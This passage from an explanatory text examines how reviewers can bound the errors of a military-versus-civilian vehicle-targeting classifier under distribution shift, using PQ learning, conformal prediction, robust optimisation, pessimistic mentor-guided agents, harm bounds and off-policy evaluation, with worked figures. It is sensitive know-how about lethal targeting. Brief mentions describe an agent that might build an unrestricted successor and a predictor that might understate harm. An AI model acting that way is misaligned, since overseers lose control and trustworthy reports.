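- The labels must have limited size in both environments. Military and civilian labels meet this condition easily, but predictions of range or speed might not.

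For networks with one hidden layer of a common smooth type, the running time grows only polynomially. For general networks with two hidden layers, ten neurons in the first and ε = 0.1, the time bound is about 2 to the power 1,265, leaving out constants and logarithms. Modern image networks have far more neurons and layers. The learner also outputs a polynomial-based predictor rather than a network, so the result doesn't certify an existing targeting network.

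Stavropoulos found in November 2026 that the standard guarantee is loose even without a shift. It limits the error to the best training error plus λ plus ε, and λ is twice the best error when nothing has shifted. If the best rule in the class had an error of 2.3% in the desert, the guaranteed limit for an identical desert would be 6.9% plus ε. A stricter acceptance condition lowers this limit to 4.6% plus ε. But Stavropoulos also proved that, for linear rules and Gaussian training inputs, a broad family of algorithms that includes gradient descent can meet the stricter condition only in time that grows at least as fast as d to a power proportional to 1/ε.

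### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

A classifier that may decline to label individual vehicles has three possible answers: military, civilian and no answer. Researchers call this selective classification, and it goes back to 1950s work on reading printed characters. The obvious method is to answer only when the classifier's own score is high.

Suppose the desert classifier labels a vehicle only when its score for that label is at least 0.98, and under this rule it mislabels 0.5% of desert vehicles. Suppose also that the town's bakery runs 200 vans of a model that was absent from the desert and scores 0.99 as military. If these vans make up 1% of the town's traffic, the classifier mislabels that 1% with high confidence. Raising the threshold may not help. In a linear classifier, the score rises with distance from the learned boundary, so a vehicle unlike anything in the desert can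 score higher than any real tank.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Perturbations* that with any refusal rule fixed without field images, an opponent who finds one image the classifier mislabels without refusing can keep repeating it. A sudden cluster of 200 near-identical vans is suspicious, but a classifier that examines each van alone can't detect it.

A threshold can still be useful when testers have labelled a sample from the town. If they fix the threshold in advance, they can count the classifier's mistakes above it and calculate an exact limit on the error rate there. The guarantee comes from the labelled sample rather than the threshold itself.

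### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed PQ learning, named after the training distribution P and field distribution Q. The learner receives labelled training images and unlabelled field images, and outputs a classifier and a rule for refusing. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must limit two quantities to ε:

- the share of field vehicles that it accepts and mislabels
- the share of training-type vehicles that it refuses

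The second limit may seem odd, since the commander will use the system in the town. But no method can promise few refusals in every town, because the town may have nothing in common with the desert. What follows instead is

share refused in the field ≤ share refused in training + total variation distance

If the classifier refuses 5% of desert vehicles and the distance is 0.33, it may refuse up to 38% of the town's vehicles, or 7,600. A second limit depends on how unfamiliar the vehicles are. For inputs at most ten times as likely in the town as in the desert, refusals make up a share of all town traffic that is at most ten times the desert refusal rate. If the classifier refuses 1% of desert vehicles, that share is at most 10%.

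The error limit ε is a share of all field vehicles, not just those the classifier accepts, and a reviewer could easily misread it. If the classifier refuses 90% of the town's vehicles and ε is 5%, half of its answers could be wrong. Like any limit on overall error, ε also barely constrains the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian when military vehicles are so rare.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave an algorithm called Rejectron:

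1. Train a classifier h on the labelled desert images.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on the desert images but disagrees with it on many of the town images not yet refused.
3. Refuse every input on which that rule and h disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the town images.

This is close to training a critic, except that Rejectron turns each disagreement into a refusal. Every round refuses more than a share ε of the town images, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Few mistakes remain at the end if the correct rule belongs to the class. That rule agrees with h on all the desert images, because h made no training errors. If h still mislabelled more than a share ε of the accepted town images, the search would therefore have found the correct rule and continued.

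With n images from each environment and VC dimension d, the proven limit on training refusals is

√[8d ln(2n)/n] + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and the limit on field errors is twice that. For a linear classifier with ten measurements (d = 11) and 95% confidence, 3,000 images of each kind give an error limit of 104%, which is useless. With 300,000 of each it is about 12.5%, and reaching 5% takes about 2.2 million. A sharper proof could improve the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the square root is unavoidable for some classes.

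The guarantee also assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't cover the relief agency's lorries. Noise weakens it further. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of vehicles in both environments, no method can guarantee error and refusal rates below the order of √η, which is about 15% when η is 2.3%.

In a small demonstration, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters. One test included many copies of letters it had misread, and another mixed in capitals. A variant of Rejectron mostly refused the repeated letters and the capitals, and accuracy stayed high on the letters it accepted. The variant uses no training labels, so developers can add it to a classifier someone else trained, but it may refuse more cases than necessary.

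### Cheaper algorithms and the cost of refusing

Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labels, which is computationally hard even for simple classes of rules. Slice-and-Dice, the algorithm in Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), uses an easier procedure. It separates the images that h labels military from those it labels civilian. Within each group, it trains models to recognise town images while almost never mistaking a desert image for one, and then refuses the images they recognise. Developers could approximate this with ordinary classifiers by heavily penalising them for mistaking desert images for town images.

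Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found that when nothing is known about the training inputs, an efficient method for refusing whole environments gives an efficient method for refusing single cases, and vice versa. If a TDS learner rejects the town, its rejection reveals a slight statistical difference between the desert and town images. Their algorithm repeats this test to divide the inputs into regions. It refuses cases in regions where nearly all images come from the town, and uses the learner's classifier in regions the learner accepts. In regions where nearly all images come from the desert, it can give any answer, because few town vehicles fall there.

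The link also shows that, without assumptions about the training inputs, both tasks are at least as hard for linear rules as a learning problem for which no efficient method was known in May 2026. This difficulty disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs of its own choosing before it receives any field images. For vehicles, this would mean staging whatever scenes the algorithm selected.

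Other work assumes well-behaved training inputs instead. Goel and colleagues gave the first PQ algorithms for linear rules that run in manageable time as measurements are added, provided the training inputs are Gaussian and ε is fixed. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a filter that discards field cases in rounds until certain averages over the remaining cases are at most a set multiple of their training values. Each round removes at least a minimum share of cases, which limits the number of rounds in any field environment.

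Refusals can also have a price. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for an error and a smaller fixed amount ρ for a refusal. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the desert labels, and chooses refusals to minimise the cost under the worst of them. If the correct rule is in the class, the average cost per vehicle is at most

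ρ × total variation distance + 2d log₂(3n)/n

With ρ = 0.1, a distance of 0.33, d = 11 and 3,000 images from each environment, this is 0.033 + 0.096, or about 0.13. The same images gave a useless limit under PQ learning. But the 0.13 is an average over possible samples, not a limit that holds with 95% confidence, and it combines errors and refusals in one number. It also depends on choosing refusals according to their penalty. A classifier that instead refuses every vehicle whose label the training data leave uncertain may refuse all of them, even in the desert.

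### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction adds a refusal rule to any classifier that gives scores, and it needs far less data. Developers choose a permitted failure rate α and proceed as follows:

1. Train the classifier, and keep n labelled images aside for calibration.
2. Give each calibration image a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label.
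3. Sort the scores from low to high. Let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose strangeness score is at most q.

If exactly one label remains, the system answers. If both or neither remain, it refuses.

For example, suppose nine calibration vehicles have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, and the permitted failure rate is 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60.

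| Probability of "military" | Score for "military" | Score for "civilian" | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Military | Flag |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Both | Refuse |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Civilian | No flag |

If a new vehicle comes from the same conditions as the calibration vehicles, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The set therefore contains the correct label at least 80% of the time. This share is called coverage. The 80% bound holds however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier refuses more often or gives less useful sets.

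Coverage is measured over all vehicles, including those for which the system keeps both labels. If the system keeps both labels for half the vehicles and answers for the rest, 95% coverage allows up to 10% of its answers to be wrong.

The guarantee weakens in a new environment. The total variation distance, this time measured on images and labels together, limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that the set contains the correct label. At a distance of 0.3, coverage of 95% in the desert could fall to 65% in the town. Coverage would fall to 0.7 × 95% = 66.5%, for example, if 30% of the town's vehicles were half hidden, the set omitted the correct label for every one of them, and the other vehicles resembled the desert's.

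Knowing the kind of shift can give a much better limit. Suppose only the mix of vehicles changed between the desert and the town. The distance would then be 0.33 and the general limit about 62%. But two in three vehicles in the desert were civilian, so 95% coverage there means that coverage among civilian vehicles was at least 92.5%. Almost all the vehicles in the town are civilian, so coverage there can't be much below 92.5%.

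### Versions for particular shifts

The basic method has variants that need different data.

| Version | What it guarantees | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Average coverage over all vehicles | Labelled vehicles from the field, or from identical conditions | Can neglect the rare class |
| Class-conditional | Coverage for military and civilian vehicles separately | Enough labelled vehicles of each class | Assumes each class still looks the same |
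| Weighted | Average coverage under covariate shift | Labelled desert vehicles, unlabelled town images and correct weights | Refuses or fails where overlap is missing |
| Online | Average coverage over a long run | The correct label soon after each decision | Early mistakes may be numerous |

The class-conditional version computes a separate q for each class. Suppose the system flags a vehicle only when "military" is the one remaining label. It can then flag a civilian vehicle only if it has wrongly excluded the civilian label, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the rate of such exclusions among civilian vehicles. This limit still holds under pure prior shift, where only the proportions of the classes change.

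The false-positive rate had to be below 0.053% for at most 10% of the town's flags to be civilian. If developers used the 2,000 desert civilian vehicles for calibration, they could meet this on average by keeping "civilian" as a possible label unless a vehicle was stranger than all 2,000. The false-positive rate, averaged over possible calibration sets, would then be at most 1 in 2,001, or 0.05%. An unlucky calibration set would give a higher rate. The exact 95% upper limit on the rate for a single set is 0.15%, the same as for a test of 2,000 vehicles with no false flags. A setting this strict would probably also refuse many military vehicles, which would raise the civilian share of flags again.

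The weighted version weights each calibration vehicle by how much likelier its image is in the town than in the desert. It also weights the new vehicle, and if that vehicle has too large a share of the total weight, the system keeps both labels. In the nine-vehicle example, suppose every calibration vehicle has weight 1 and the new one has weight 4. The calibration vehicles then make up 9/13 of the total, or 69%, which is less than the required 80%, so the system refuses. A half-hidden vehicle has infinite weight, so the system always refuses if the developers have estimated that weight correctly. If their estimate is too low, the system may answer without any guarantee.

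The online version adjusts the permitted failure rate as labels arrive. After each failure the system lowers the rate and becomes more cautious, and after each success it raises the rate slightly. If α_t is the current setting and α the goal, the update is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − failure_t)

where failure_t is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The settings can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the average failure rate must approach α for any sequence of vehicles, even one an opponent chose. With α = 5% as both goal and first setting, and γ = 0.01, it is within 9.6 points of the goal after 1,000 labelled vehicles and within about 1 point after 10,000.

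This suits a forecaster who learns the outcome every evening. In targeting, the correct label may arrive only after a strike or not at all, and usually nobody investigates the vehicles the system left alone. The guarantee also allows a run of early failures as long as later successes balance them, but those successes don't help the people harmed by the early failures.

### Testing a detector on objects it has never met

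The town's fire engine doesn't belong to any vehicle type in the training data. Many systems add a detector that measures how far an image is from the training images and refuses it if the distance exceeds a threshold. Developers usually report the share of unfamiliar objects the detector refuses and the share of familiar ones it refuses by mistake.

Testers can estimate the first rate by removing whole vehicle types from the training data and then showing them to the detector. Each type counts as one trial, however many images it has. If a detector refused all of ten removed types, and these were a random sample of the types it might meet, it could still accept up to 26% of types. The removed types also have to be realistic, because a detector that refuses aircraft and shipping containers may still accept a fire engine, which has wheels, a cab and a long metal object on its roof. Testers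 should also use the field viewing angle. In the partial-library test, when a vehicle was missing from the library at that angle, the network identified it as one of the vehicles it had seen at that angle.

When unfamiliar cases are rare, even a good detector mostly refuses familiar ones. Suppose 20 of the town's 20,000 vehicles are of unfamiliar types, and the detector refuses 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It refuses 18 unfamiliar vehicles and 999 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its refusals are of unfamiliar vehicles. An operator who reviews the first twenty refusals will probably find nothing unusual, and may stop looking carefully.

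### When refused vehicles reach a hurried operator

If a person decides the refused cases, the error of the whole process is

share accepted and mislabelled + (share refused × the operator's error rate on refused vehicles)

PQ learning limits only the errors the classifier makes on vehicles it labels. If the classifier mislabels 5% of all vehicles and refuses 38%, and the operator mislabels 10% of the refused vehicles, the total error rate is 8.8%.

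The operator's error rate probably depends on the time available. Suppose the town's 20,000 vehicles pass in one day and the classifier refuses the 6,000 that are half hidden. Reviewing those at a minute each would take 100 hours. Two operators on eight-hour shifts would have under ten seconds for each one.

If half-hidden traffic has the usual mix, 30 of the 6,000 vehicles are military and 5,970 are civilian. Suppose an operator with a minute to decide wrongly approves 1% of the civilian vehicles, and one with ten seconds wrongly approves 5%. The first operator adds about 60 civilian vehicles to the target list, and the second adds about 299. Even if both find all 30 military vehicles, civilian vehicles make up 67% of the first list and 91% of the second. A classifier with a 5% false-positive rate under trees would also have flagged about 299 civilian vehicles by itself, so refusing these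 cases doesn't reduce the number of civilian vehicles on the list when the operator has only ten seconds.

These operator rates are invented, so a real test has to measure them. The test should show operators images that the classifier refused, at the expected pace and mix, because the branches that hide a vehicle from the classifier also hide it from the operator. Testers should also compare operators who see the classifier's withheld guess with those who don't, since the guess may influence them in the cases where it is least reliable.

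Kalai and Kanade mention the burden of human follow-up, but their model assigns every refusal the same penalty. In a targeting cell, each additional refusal leaves less time to review the others, so the burden of each one grows with the length of the queue. A refusal rate that seems manageable in a trial with a hundred vehicles may produce more cases than the cell can review when there are six thousand.

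The queue also needs a rule for vehicles that no operator reviews. If the system uses the classifier's best guess for them, the refusal has no effect and the guarantee no longer applies. If they stay off the target list, the classifier's refusals endanger no civilians, but military vehicles go unflagged. If operators review only half of the 6,000 vehicles, they would miss about 15 of the 30 military ones. A commander under pressure may be tempted to switch to the best guess, so the reviewer should find out who can change this setting.

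The classifier may also refuse more often in some districts than in others. If one district has more trees, its drivers depend more on the hurried operator. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where uneven refusals could themselves cause harm. They recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all. In the town, testers could start with the half-hidden civilian vehicles. If they labelled a random sample of 299 and the classifier flagged none, they could support a claim that the false-positive rate for those drivers is at most 1%, with no operator involved.

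## Deciding by the worst plausible case

Labelling 299 half-hidden vehicles may take longer than the commander is willing to wait. Until someone labels them, several descriptions of the town remain plausible, and the reviewer can judge the classifier by how it would perform under the worst of them. Methods that work this way are conservative. Some cover a set of possible shifts and others a set of possible models of the world, but none protects against possibilities outside its set.

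### If a share of the traffic could be anything

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over a stated set of distributions. A reviewer with a finished classifier needs only that classifier's worst-case error over the same set.

In the simplest set, a share 1 − η of field cases comes from the training distribution, and the remaining share η can be anything at all, including cases chosen by an opponent who has studied the classifier. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, give the worst expected loss as (1 − η) times the average loss plus η times the largest possible loss. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, this becomes

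err(h, Q) ≤ (1 − η) × err(h, P) + η

For the desert classifier and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 2.3% + 10% = 12.1%. Using the exact upper limit of 2.8% for the desert error raises it to 12.5%. The formula makes no assumption about the labels in the unknown tenth, so it covers relief lorries as well as trees.

However, the other nine-tenths must match the desert exactly, including its mix of vehicles. If a share 1 − η of the town's traffic had the desert mix, at least (1 − η)/3 of the town's vehicles would be military. Only 0.5% are, so η must be at least 98.5%, which makes the bound useless. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) makes the general point that a worst-case set that ignores the structure of the shift must be very large to cover the field environment, which leads to overcautious decisions.

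The reviewer can avoid this by applying the formula to each class separately. If 10% of civilian vehicles and 10% of military ones could differ in any way from those tested, the false-positive rate is at most 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%, and the miss rate is at most 14.5%. At those limits, the system could flag about 2,170 civilian vehicles and 86 military ones in the town, so 96% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian.

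A 10% limit on the civilian share allows at most 11 civilian flags in the town, so flagging all of the relief agency's dozen lorries would be enough to exceed the limit.

If a reviewer counts deaths instead of mistakes, the largest possible loss has no obvious limit. If the worst plausible strike hits a bus with 50 passengers, η = 0.1 adds five expected deaths to every decision. Chen and colleagues handle unlimited losses by learning a region that contains nearly all the training cases. They let the unknown share vary freely inside that region and bound the rest with a separate assumption about extreme losses.

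### Who chooses η

The training data don't determine η, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They treat it as a budget for robustness and usually tune it on held-out data. In one experiment they predicted house prices in western California from data on the east, choosing η by holding out blocks of the east in turn. Their average error was 13% lower than the best rival method's. But a value chosen this way is suited to the differences within the east. For the desert classifier, it would be suited to the differences between desert sites, none of which has trees.

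Images of the town can set only a lower limit on η. If 30% of civilian vehicles are half hidden and nothing in the desert resembled them, η is at least 30%. An upper limit has to come from ownership records, people who know the town, or a labelled sample.

The reviewer can also ask how large η could be before the vendor's claim fails. Suppose the vendor claims a false-positive rate below 2%, and the desert rate was 1%. The formula guarantees this only if

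η ≤ (2% − 1%) / (100% − 1%) = 1.01%

or about 200 of the town's civilian vehicles. The half-hidden ones alone exceed that thirtyfold. The vendor may reply that the classifier copes well with trees, but that is a different claim and needs its own test.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, note that robust methods usually assume that the developers know the set of possible shifts. They study what to do when the training data only partly determine that set. Suppose the desert sites differed in light but never in vegetation. The data might then show how the classifier responds to a change of light, but many responses to vegetation would fit the data equally well. Their method takes the worst case over every model that fits the training data and over every shift that each model allows. They derived it for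 linear models and tested it on gene-expression data. As more of the test data came from unseen environments, the errors of existing robust methods rose further above the achievable level.

Developers can also train a classifier to do well in the worst case, though this usually lowers its average accuracy. In a test on classifying online comments, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 89% accuracy on average but only 2% in the worst of 16 groups. Their method gave 83% on average and 52% in the worst group. These gains may not extend to classifiers that use tabular data, such as most phone records. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), robust optimisation has proved ineffective against real shifts in such data.

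### Acting on the worst of several world-models

A system that chooses actions over time needs more than a bound on one batch of images, because its actions affect what happens next. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this setting. It has a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent does the following:

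1. Take the world-models with the greatest weight until together they hold more than a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. For each possible plan, find the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. Choose the plan for which this lowest reward is highest.
4. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. Defer to the mentor if the mentor's plan looks better by more than a random margin, or if even the chosen plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

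The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The designers needn't be able to describe it. Let w_E be the starting weight of a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

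(1 − β) / w_E

Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this pessimistic model from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model among those it considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or defers.

The theorem assumes that the list includes both the true world, with some starting weight w_E, and the gloomy version of it. If w_E is one in a million, a 5% limit on the probability requires β = 99.999995%. At β = 95%, the formula gives a limit of 50,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period of decisions by the mentor could raise the true world's weight before the agent takes over.

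Even with suitable weights, the theorem is poorly suited to targeting. It covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once a mentor has approved a strike on a civilian car, it no longer restrains the agent from causing that event. The agent must also be able to tell from its history and proposed action whether E would occur. If a relief lorry and an army lorry have identical records, strikes on them count as the same event.

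The agent's performance eventually matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero, but the theorems don't bound how long either takes. The exact method is also too slow to run except with very simple models.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst-case search with a simpler device. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times so that the agent can learn. If

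L ≥ 2^(K + C)

the agent never causes E before a mentor does. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a fixed constant. This safety result no longer depends on the weight of the true world, although the performance result still does. The price is that each extra bit doubles the L required. Leaving C aside, an event that takes 50 bits to describe needs an L of about 10¹⁵, and the proven limit on how often the agent must defer for safety grows in proportion to L.

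Ebtekar and Cohen list the remaining problems: no computer can run the agent exactly, the agent avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and it might build a successor without the restriction. They also say experiments are still needed.

Some dependence on the mentor seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, in which case the rate of asking can fall towards zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the guarantee to earning high reward as well as avoiding catastrophe. In a targeting cell, the mentor would be the operator, and applying these theorems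 would require assuming that the operator is reliable with ten seconds per vehicle.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how likely a particular action is to cause harm. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true, though nobody knows which. If every member's estimate of the probability of harm is below some number, the true probability is below it too. Including implausible theories would make the method far too cautious, so it drops those with low probability given the evidence.

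Suppose a drone is watching a column of lorries near an army depot, and "harm" means that the lorry about to be struck is civilian. The weights and probabilities in this example are invented.

| Theory | Weight after the evidence | Chance that the lorry is civilian | Kept at α = 0.05 | Kept at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army column | 0.90 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Army column with hired civilian lorries | 0.08 | 30% | Yes | Yes |
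| Relief convoy | 0.02 | 95% | No | Yes |
| Upper limit on harm | | | 30% | 95% |

The method keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The relief-convoy theory has a weight of 0.02 out of a combined 1.00, so the method keeps it at α = 0.01 but not at α = 0.05. The upper limit on the chance that the lorry is civilian is the highest estimate among the theories kept. An ordinary weighted average would put that chance at 6.1%.

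The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every decision at once, if

α < δ × the starting weight of the true theory

No theory can start with a weight above 1, so α = 0.05 cannot support a 95% guarantee. If the three theories start with equal weights, α = 0.01 does support one, and the resulting limit on the probability of harm is 95%. A simpler bound in the same paper divides by δ times the true theory's starting weight and gives 144% here. Another version needs only the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, but it requires independent data and holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

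All these results assume that the true theory is on the list. If nobody had thought to list a relief convoy, the limit would be 30% even if the agency owned every lorry. Faulty records of harm cause a similar problem. The theory "this action causes harm" and the theory "this action leads somebody to record harm" make the same predictions as long as the records are right. If investigators start recording dead civilians as fighters, the evidence will favour the second theory.

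The paper's only experiment is a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions, some of which may cause an explosion. With a low α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a high α, the safeguard usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way, and proves that this is unlikely under several assumptions about training. The guarantee is relative to what the data support, not to the truth, so it doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data. A predictor whose training data included no relief convoys could satisfy the theorem and still be wrong about this one.

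None of these papers tested its method on a weapon or a targeting task. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) provides some evidence from language-model agents that use predicted consequences to choose actions. It found that relying more heavily on these predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the safeguards sometimes stopped agents from finishing their tasks. Because the safeguards weren't worst-case bounds, the result doesn't show that such bounds fail, but it is a reason to test them in practice.

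### When withholding fire is the safe choice

Conservative methods need a safe fallback, and for a weapon the obvious choice is to hold fire. Liaw and Plaut (2025) include such a fallback in *Learning When Not to Learn*, where an agent without a mentor either follows its existing policy, which may do unlimited damage, or abstains, which always scores zero. They prove that an agent that acts on its first case, no matter how unfamiliar it is, can have an infinite expected loss. If every case is very unfamiliar, no method can learn safely when to act. They also assume that similar inputs have similar consequences, which is false for the relief agency's lorries.

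Scoring abstention at zero is reasonable for a parked lorry that a drone can keep watching. It is wrong for an incoming missile, because people die if the defender holds fire. Whether to hold fire depends on both costs. Let p be the probability that the object is civilian, F the cost of firing at a civilian object, and H the cost of sparing a military one. Firing has the lower expected cost only if pF < (1 − p)H, which means

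p < H / (F + H)

The losses below are illustrative. The first two rows use arbitrary units, and the last two give the number of deaths, assuming that a shot always destroys its target and harms nobody else.

| Decision | F | H | Fire only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked lorry that a drone can keep watching | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Lorry about to leave for the front | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Airliner with 150 aboard, or a missile that would kill 50 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
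| The same airliner, or a missile that would kill 600 | 150 | 600 | 80% |

In the town, 68% of flags are on civilian vehicles even if the classifier works as well as it did in the desert, so a flag alone doesn't justify a strike on either lorry. To bring p down to 1%, the operator would need further evidence that is about 207 times as likely to appear if the vehicle is military as if it is civilian. For the departing lorry, the ratio is about 21. The evidence also has to be independent of the flag. A second classifier trained on the same desert images might well repeat the first one's mistake.

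Using the worst case instead of the average can change the decision. For the lorry near the depot, the weighted average of 6.1% is below the 9.1% threshold for a departing lorry, but the upper limit of 95% is far above it. A reviewer should ask which of these numbers the system compares with its threshold.

In missile defence, deciding by the worst plausible case can favour either firing or holding fire. Suppose a radar contact is either an airliner carrying 150 people or a missile, and the plausible theories put the chance that it is an airliner anywhere from 5% to 60%. The worst expected toll of firing is then 0.60 × 150 = 90 deaths. If the missile would kill 50 people, the worst expected toll of holding fire is 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 deaths, so the rule favours holding fire. If the missile would kill 600, that toll rises to 570, and the rule favours firing. A safeguard that counts only the harm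 from firing would favour holding fire in both cases. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 instead compares the predicted harm of acting with that of abstaining, so it can account for deaths caused by holding fire.

The system needs a rule for cases the operator doesn't decide in time, as it did for the queue of refused vehicles, but for missile defence neither firing nor holding fire is safe by default.

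The law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The thresholds don't replace this rule, and a high value for H doesn't remove the doubt. H is also easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to strike the parked lorry can raise it from 1 to 300 and move the threshold from 1% to 75%. Commanders should therefore set values such as H before they see the classifier's output, and record their reasons.

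## Learning and evaluating from records of past decisions

A force can't test a targeting rule by using it on a town's drivers and counting how many it kills, so anyone improving or judging such a rule must work from records of decisions commanders have already made. Researchers call such methods offline. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) contrast them with online methods, which try out decisions and observe the effects, and so can have serious consequences for real people, especially early in learning.

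The simplest model covers one decision. A commander has recorded information x about a flagged vehicle and chooses either to engage or to withhold. If the commander engages, the outcome y is 1 if the strike kills a civilian and 0 if it doesn't. If the commander withholds, usually nobody finds out whether a strike would have killed a civilian or whether the vehicle was military.

### Outcomes known only for strikes

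Statisticians call this gap the selective-labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of a tool that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, which nobody can observe for defendants whom a judge kept in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the same example and calls the problem pervasive well beyond criminal justice. Developers who test the tool only on released defendants are testing it mostly on people whom judges already thought safe. Likewise, commanders probably struck the vehicles that looked most military, so a classifier's error rate may be much lower among those vehicles than among the rest.

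The miss rate can't be calculated from the records, because military vehicles that the commander did not attack have no label, and those that the classifier never flagged aren't in the records.

Hospitals have a version of this problem, because treatment decisions affect whether a patient's recovery is observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are known, and tests the rest separately against experts' guesses about what would have happened. A reviewer of a targeting system could ask for the same split, with analysts labelling a sample of the vehicles that commanders spared. The two error rates should stay separate, because the analysts' labels are only judgements.

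### Reweighting past strikes

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a proposed rule would perform from decisions that people made under a different rule. The basic method, inverse probability weighting, gives each recorded strike that the proposed rule would also have made a weight of 1/b(x), where b(x) is the chance that past commanders would strike a vehicle with that recorded information. If they struck one in ten lorries with the same recorded information, each of those strikes has a weight of ten.

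Suppose a force has records of 1,000 vehicles flagged in an earlier campaign.

| Kind of vehicle | Cases | Past chance of a strike | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Reweighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted gun, open road | 200 | 90% | 180 | 9 | 9 / 0.9 = 10 |
| Lorry, open road | 300 | 50% | 150 | 15 | 15 / 0.5 = 30 |
| Lorry near houses | 400 | 10% | 40 | 12 | 12 / 0.1 = 120 |
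| Half hidden by trees | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0, undefined |

A vendor proposes a rule to strike every vehicle of the first three kinds. In the records, 36 of 370 strikes killed civilians, or 9.7%. Reweighting raises the estimate to 160 of 900, or 17.8%. The simple average is too low because past commanders seldom struck near houses, where strikes were most dangerous to civilians, while the proposed rule would require it every time.

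If the rule also strikes half-hidden vehicles, the records can't give a single estimate of how often its strikes would kill civilians. Past commanders never struck a half-hidden vehicle, so the records would be the same whether every such strike would kill a civilian or none would. The 100 half-hidden vehicles could add anything from 0 to 100 strikes that kill civilians, so the total would be between 16% and 26% of the rule's 1,000 strikes. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) develops this approach for medical and social data, combining an estimate where overlap holds with worst-case values where it doesn't. The range is narrow enough to be useful only if the group without overlap is small.

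*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) argues that a range is the correct answer in such cases and does not indicate a weak method. The survey also lists three ways to get a single number: restrict the actions, restrict the rules under consideration, or extrapolate outcomes from other cases. Restricting the actions would mean forbidding strikes on the half-hidden vehicles. Extrapolating would mean assuming that these vehicles resemble the lorries in the open, which is the assumption the reviewer wanted to test.

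This gap may be common. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says that assuming overlap is rarely reasonable when labels are selective, because people decide the easy cases the same way every time.

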